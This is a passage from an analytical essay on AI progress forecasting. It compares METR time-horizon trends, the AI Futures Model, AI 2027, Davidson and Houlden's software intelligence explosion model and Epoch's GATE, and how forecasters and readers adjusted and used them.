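The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks, replacing METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend line that crosses the easy stretch may exaggerate how fast AI was improving there. The flexible curve also predicted withheld results better than METR's method did, but it was fitted to thousands of results, whereas a forecaster extending the trend has only a few dozen AIs to work with.

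Real work may differ much more from the benchmark. Naam compared forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). At 80% success, horizons estimated from METR's trend and AI's general capability scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario were 111 and 114 times as long, respectively.

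If the gap stayed at 33-fold, real work would lag the benchmark by about five doublings, or 22 months at the same 131-day rate. But the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October, so adding a fixed delay wouldn't correct the forecast. METR's trend can hold perfectly on METR's tasks and still give dates for automated research that are far too early.

### What forecasters expected of 2025

The AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, provided another comparison by asking 421 people to predict AI's progress during 2025. Epoch AI analysed the results. The respondents were mostly early in their careers, and half expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030.

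| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | \$16 billion | \$30.4 billion |

These are good forecasts for the benchmarks, apart from Cybench. Some respondents made that forecast worse by ignoring the existing trend and arguing that companies wouldn't want to publish high scores, because these might attract scrutiny. Simple extrapolation failed on revenue, though. Many respondents assumed it would grow two- or threefold a year, which from an accurate starting figure gives at most \$19 billion. Revenue grew nearly fivefold.

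People who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted faster progress on the benchmarks than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. One year of benchmark results therefore gave little evidence about whose longer-term forecasts were right. Epoch AI points out that some people have long timelines because they doubt that benchmark scores measure progress towards human-level AI, and those people can still predict the scores well.

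### Simple and detailed models side by side

Kwa's eight-parameter model put 99% automation of AI research in 2032. Forecasts made around the same time with the 33-parameter AI Futures Model put the Automated Coder in late 2029 using Kokotajlo's inputs and early 2032 using Lifland's. The two models' dates aren't directly comparable because the milestones differ, but the choice of inputs mattered at least as much as the choice of model. Kokotajlo and Lifland disagreed by more than two years using the same detailed model, while Lifland's date was close to Kwa's.

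Kwa concludes that the larger model's results are fairly robust to simplification, which suggests that much of the detail can be removed without changing the broad picture. This is weaker evidence that the picture is right, because Kwa based the simple model on the AI Futures Model, wrote it up in about 15 hours, and took the inputs from other timeline models and from asking around. Both models also rely on similar projections of chips and staff.

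The three-parameter uplift model and the full model are even more closely related, because the same forecasters used the same estimates of today's coding uplift and its growth in both. An error in those estimates would affect both models. Their similar dates show only that the full model's extra parts, as they operate before the Automated Coder arrives, have little effect on the forecast date.

In August, Kokotajlo's dates from time horizons, revenue and uplift nearly matched, and he found a fourth sign of agreement in the *AI 2027* grades. The grades implied mid-2027 if progress ran at 75% of the scenario's pace and early 2028 if it ran at 60%. The first three methods share a simulation, and if their errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging them gives an error only 7% smaller than that of a single method. The scenario is a somewhat different kind of evidence, but he had helped write it,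 and the grades use some of the same measures.

### The surprise of November 2026

The agreement lasted less than three months. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November, implied that AI was speeding up progress by more than almost every run of the model had allowed. Lifland and colleagues responded by putting several simple extrapolations beside the full model, which they restricted to runs that matched the new estimate:

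| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Full model, matched to the November speed-up | February 2027 |
| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growing uplift per point of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's small takeoff model | Some time in 2027 |
| Share of tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Employees' reported uplift | Mid-2028 |

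Davidson's small model assumes that better software alone can keep progress accelerating. The four methods that extend trends leave out any further speed-up from automation, and all give later dates than the full model. But the full model's February date comes from the few, unusual runs in which AI had sped up progress that much. In a typical one of these runs, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. If the real speed-up had another cause, these runs match the evidence for the wrong reason.

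When the forecasters added a second data point, requiring runs to also show a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the forecast dates moved later because the remaining runs had slower growth. The forecast was this sensitive to one data point because it relied on so few observations.

The new evidence is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's central estimate that Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different analysis choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including AIs from every developer gives 1.4. If AI caused 80% of the increase, the all-developer figure implies that AI sped up progress by a factor of only 1.3, rather than the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues used. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate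 its recent acceleration, or that its AIs are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' AIs.

Every method in the table is also affected by the same recent burst of progress, and several use Anthropic's data. The agreement on 2027 is therefore much like the agreement in August.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that the METR assessment is evidence about automating AI research, not about whether superintelligence would soon follow. People with long timelines often expect a delay between the two, for instance because AI companies will struggle to collect data on work outside AI research. The AI Futures Model treats the step from automated research to superintelligence as more AI research, so when users enter evidence of faster research, its forecast date for superintelligence also becomes earlier.

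Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic sped up partly because it had more computing power for experiments. If so, AI caused less of the speedup, and progress could slow when growth in the supply of chips slows. A simple trend line can't separate the two causes. The AI Futures Model has a term for each, but to use them the forecasters would need to know how much computing power Anthropic uses for experiments.

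## How authors and readers use detailed models

The AI Futures Project's members adjust their simulation's dates when making their own forecasts. In December 2025, the model with Lifland's inputs gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder, but Lifland's own forecast was mid-2032. Most of the difference was an allowance for undiscovered mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. Kokotajlo moved his own dates back by a year. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead thought the model was too confident, so he lowered its chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

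### From simulated worlds to the real one

In *Escape from Model-Land* (2019), Erica Thompson and Leonard Smith explain why forecasters need to correct the probabilities their models produce. If 70% of a model's runs reach a milestone by 2030, forecasters need a separate reason to think the runs resemble reality before they give the milestone a 70% chance. Weather forecasters have that reason because they have checked thousands of next-day forecasts against the actual weather. Where outcomes arrive too slowly for this, Thompson and Smith think experts have to judge how far to trust the model. The IPCC did so in its 2013 report, where it judged the range covering 90% of its models' warming projections only "likely" to contain the true value. In IPCC usage, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%.

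Halstead's correction has a similar effect. It is equivalent to giving 80% of the weight to the model and 20% to a vaguer view with a 20% chance of an Automated Coder by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2035. That is a reasonable way to treat a model nobody has been able to test, although the weights are guesses too.

Lifland's correction is harder to justify because it also moves the median. A data shortage would delay AI, but undiscovered mistakes could move the date either way. Lifland expects them to cause delays on balance, including in takeoff. But Lifland's final adjustment to the takeoff forecast raised the chance of reaching superintelligence within three years of the Automated Coder from 43% to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with making chips and running the wider economy.

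Lifland defends the delay by pointing to an earlier one. The *AI 2027* model's median forecast for a superhuman coder was December 2028, and Lifland had moved it to 2030. In December 2025 and again in August 2026, Lifland was glad of the change because 2030 looked closer to the truth. But no superhuman coder had arrived, so Lifland was comparing one forecast with another. By November 2026, the group thought that a Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone, would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody slowed AI down. If that is right, the original December 2028 forecast was better, and both delays made the forecasts less accurate.

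Kokotajlo had a similar experience in December 2025, when he noticed that his intuitions pointed to earlier dates than the model did. He decided that his intuitions were probably wrong and moved his forecast later, but the November evidence favours the intuitions.

These corrections make some of the detail redundant. Lifland's correction added about 18 months, more than the roughly one-year effect of adding experiment compute to the model. There is little point in refining a mechanism that moves the date by two months if the forecaster then adds a guess of 18 months. But to correct a model, a forecaster needs to know what it contains. Lifland could allow for a data shortage because the model explicitly assumes that data keeps pace with algorithms. A trend line already includes whatever effect data had in the past, so it is much less clear how much to add for a shortage.

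### Four lines of code and forty pages

A model can be tiny and still attract the complaint that it is too detailed. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start at the point where AI has taken over all the research at an AI company. Each human researcher has given way to 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast, and the company gets no more chips. If $S$ is the quality of software and $L$ is research labour, then software grows at the rate

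$$\frac{\dot S}{S} \propto L^{\alpha\lambda}S^{-\beta}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the importance of labour relative to experiments, $\lambda$ accounts for the effort wasted when many researchers work in parallel, and $\beta$ sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. Once AIs do the research, better software means proportionally more labour, so the growth rate becomes proportional to $S^{\alpha\lambda-\beta}$. Progress speeds up if $r = \alpha\lambda/\beta$ is above 1. The ratio $r$ is also the number of times software doubles when the total research labour spent on it doubles.

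The program doubles the quality of software, works out how long that took, lowers $r$ a little because software is nearer its ultimate limit, and repeats. Davidson says the core is four lines of code. Most of the paper's 40 pages explain the inputs:

| Input | Values used | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 to 32 times, median 8 | A survey of five researchers, earlier forecasts and a simple economic formula |
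| Returns to research, $r$ | About a 60% chance of being above 1 | Past progress in image recognition, with adjustments |
| Distance to the limits of software | 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace | Rough estimates and interviews |

The simulation gives about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress happen within one year, and about a 20% chance of at least ten.

A reader on LessWrong objected that the model was "far more detailed than its inputs are known". Davidson and Houlden had guessed that learning algorithms better than the brain's could make AI 3 to 30 times as efficient. The reader asked why the figure couldn't be 300 or 3 million, since known physical limits hardly constrain it. When Davidson answered that the model was very simple, the reader clarified that the worry was about the whole presentation, because people who saw the Monte Carlo simulation and economic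 equations but didn't spend hours on the paper would think it contained more evidence than it did. Pindyck makes much the same complaint about climate models.

Davidson accepted part of this criticism. He agreed that the range for the limits of software was probably too narrow, added warnings about it, and removed the word "exactly" from a description of what the paper would estimate. An earlier draft had more warnings, but reviewers found them excessive. He disagreed that less detail would have improved the forecast. He argued that writing down precise assumptions lets other people inspect and change them, and that without the simulation he would have had a worse idea of what his own guesses implied.

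Davidson is right about the simulation, but the reader found the input that matters most for the extreme results. Because the limit is at most 16 years of progress away, no run can produce 30 years of progress, and only about half can produce ten, whatever the other inputs are. One of the paper's main conclusions is that progress won't become 30 times as fast without a major new approach to AI. The paper explains that this would take enormous gains in efficiency, but the simulation can't test the claim because its input range rules those gains out. A wider range would fix this without removing any equations. It would probably change the ten-year figure much more than the three-year one, which depends less on where the limit is.

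A bad input does little harm if the answer barely depends on it, so another reader went too far in arguing that a calculation is only as accurate as its worst input and that a hunch would therefore be better. Anyone can use four lines of code to check which inputs barely affect the answer.

### What people learned from *GATE*

It is harder to see what drives the results of Epoch AI's *GATE*, which models the whole economy. Epoch put it online so that people can change the inputs and see how the results change. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) write that Epoch designed the model for qualitative insight, not precise predictions. With the default settings, the world economy grows 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely.

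Potlogea and Ho learned the most by trying to slow growth in *GATE*. With the default settings, growth could pass 20% a year when AI could do only 30% of tasks, although they had expected the remaining tasks to hold the economy back more. They then switched on all three of the model's optional add-ons, which tend to slow growth, but it still reached 12% a year once AI could do 40% of tasks. They didn't keep adding bottlenecks until growth looked normal, because at some point they would have been forcing the model to produce the result they wanted.

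The model's investment figure shows the limits of this kind of exploration. *GATE*'s ideal planner would have spent \$25 trillion on AI in 2025, about 24% of the world's output, when the most famous real project had commitments of \$500 billion. Allowing for research that benefits others barely changed the figure, and adding investor uncertainty lowered it only to about 15% of output. Potlogea and Ho list many possible reasons for the gap, including regulation, taxes and errors in the model, but can't tell which matters most. They still take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but the evidence is weak because an error in the model could account for the whole gap. They are also somewhat reassured that critics call *GATE* both too aggressive and too conservative, but a model criticized from both sides can still be far from the truth.

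Epoch AI also published outside reviews of *GATE*. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, spent about three hours on the paper and thought it improved on earlier work in modelling the loop in which AI earns money that pays for more chip factories. But Greenblatt couldn't tell how important many of the other components were, and asked whether including the computing power used to run AIs changed the results at all. Modellers can answer this by switching the component off and reporting what changes, as Potlogea and Ho did with the add-ons. Readers shouldn't have to work it out themselves, especially when the sandbox was slow and one of Greenblatt's simulations never finished.

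Greenblatt's more serious objection was that *GATE* effectively leaves out AI that is faster or better than people at research. Even its 95th-percentile scenario was much slower than Greenblatt's median takeoff, and no change to the inputs seemed able to close the gap.

The economist Ben Golub was more enthusiastic in his review, also published by Epoch AI. He praised the way *GATE* treats better software and better hardware differently. He accepted that some of the equations were controversial, but thought that writing them down gave economists "a starting point to argue about". For example, *GATE* uses a fixed number for how well AI can replace people at different tasks, but Golub expects this to change as AI moves from assisting experts to supervising them.

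Golub also wanted a simpler version that showed the main idea, because the full model didn't make it clear enough to explain to a colleague on the way to the car park. A simpler version would also help answer Greenblatt's question. If it gives nearly the same growth path, the components it leaves out matter little for growth, though they may still matter for something else.

### Questions that need a mechanism

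A trend line can't show what would happen if a government limited computing power, because it contains no term for computing power. The AI Futures Project began simulating training runs in August partly to study such policies. The results depend on numbers that nobody has measured well. Suppose a limit cut the computing power for a company's experiments by 90% but left its research labour unchanged, and that the two had equal weight before the cut. Research effort would fall by 71% under the AI Futures Model's assumption about how well labour can replace experiments, by 54% under the higher of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, and by 90% if labour can't replace experiments at all.

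So the model can support the conclusion that a limit would slow research considerably, but not a precise figure for the delay. As with the epidemic scenarios, nobody could observe the same years without the policy. *GATE* can't yet answer many policy questions either. Golub thought taxes and subsidies would be easy to add and could change the dates a great deal.

Modelling mechanisms also helps researchers decide what to measure. On AXRP, Lifland recalled that in the AI Futures Model even unlimited coding labour would speed up software progress only about 15-fold, so a very fast takeoff would probably have to come mostly from better research taste. Lifland therefore wanted somebody to measure how quickly AI's research taste improves as AI becomes more capable, which had hardly been studied in public. When P-Zero Research's early results arrived, Lifland could put them straight into the model.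 A forecaster using only a trend in time horizons would have had no obvious way to use them.

A shared model can show where two people disagree. In August 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland both thought that a top researcher's taste was about four times as good as the median researcher's, but they disagreed about how fast AI climbs that scale. Kokotajlo used a value of 3 and Lifland used 2.3. This difference explains part of the gap between their takeoff forecasts, and further tests could narrow it. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* similarly traces much of a wider dispute to whether $r$ is above 1. It attributes the lack of agreement to flawed data and models, and calls for experiments to find out.

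Entering your own values into a model helps only if you accept its equations. Some critics of *AI 2027* think its basic assumptions determine the result whatever values are chosen, and that forecasters should therefore spend their time testing those assumptions. One of *AI 2027*'s forecasters replied that their model doesn't assume an explosion, since many runs contain none, and that sceptics can enter values that make one unlikely. That is a fair reply to someone who doubts the values, but it doesn't help someone like Greenblatt, who found that no setting in *GATE* seemed to represent the disagreement.

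### How readers took *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* reached far more people than these technical disputes did. Its website had almost a million visitors in the first few weeks, and a video about it later got millions of views. According to titotal, *AI 2027* may have succeeded because it combined a gripping story with research that looked rigorous. A casual reader would see the graphs and assume the dates came from solid data or a good understanding of AI, but titotal thought they came from neither.

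The simulations influenced the story less than such a reader would probably think. Lifland told AXRP that the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing in 2024. The timelines and takeoff models came later, when changing the story's dates would have meant a lot of rewriting. The takeoff model influenced the spacing between some milestones, but otherwise the team used the two models mainly to explain its reasoning. The website advertised trend extrapolations, expert feedback and war games. One critic would have preferred the website to call the scenario a best guess that used mathematics to combine intuitions. One of the forecasters agreed that the takeoff forecast was guesswork.

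Nobody has tested how much the simulations added to the story's success. Lifland credits much of that success to Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. Lifland also thinks that the title did much to focus attention on 2027, and that some readers were annoyed to learn that year wasn't the team's median forecast. Journalists attributed Lifland's forecasts to the better-known Kokotajlo even though Lifland's name was next to the graphs, so the team decided to display Kokotajlo's forecasts instead.

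Lifland thinks the attention *AI 2027* received did more good than harm, because many readers came to take fast progress more seriously. The team had also hoped that people would build on the work with alternative scenarios and detailed arguments about particular inputs, but got only a few good ones. One reader, who had spent more than a decade forecasting new technologies, ranked the report in the top 1% of its kind, and added that people who simply believe a report's conclusion tend to do badly. This reader thought such models should be used to explore what different assumptions would lead to.

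Some people had based life decisions on what titotal called "shoddy toy models", and this worried titotal most. Titotal advised choosing plans that hold up however AI turns out, and avoiding any that would backfire badly if the forecast were wrong. Michelle Ma, who works on AI governance, replied in *The practical value of flawed models* that such plans may not exist in that field, or may not be very good. Ma also argued that being unprepared for fast progress could do much more harm than preparing for it unnecessarily. People Ma knew in governance had considered short timelines in career decisions, but as far as Ma knew, none had relied on *AI 2027* alone.

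Whether a flawed forecast is good enough depends on the decision. Correcting the mistakes in the *AI 2027* model cut its estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. A precaution that costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent is worthwhile at either probability. But only the first supports giving up a degree because superhuman coders will probably arrive before graduation.
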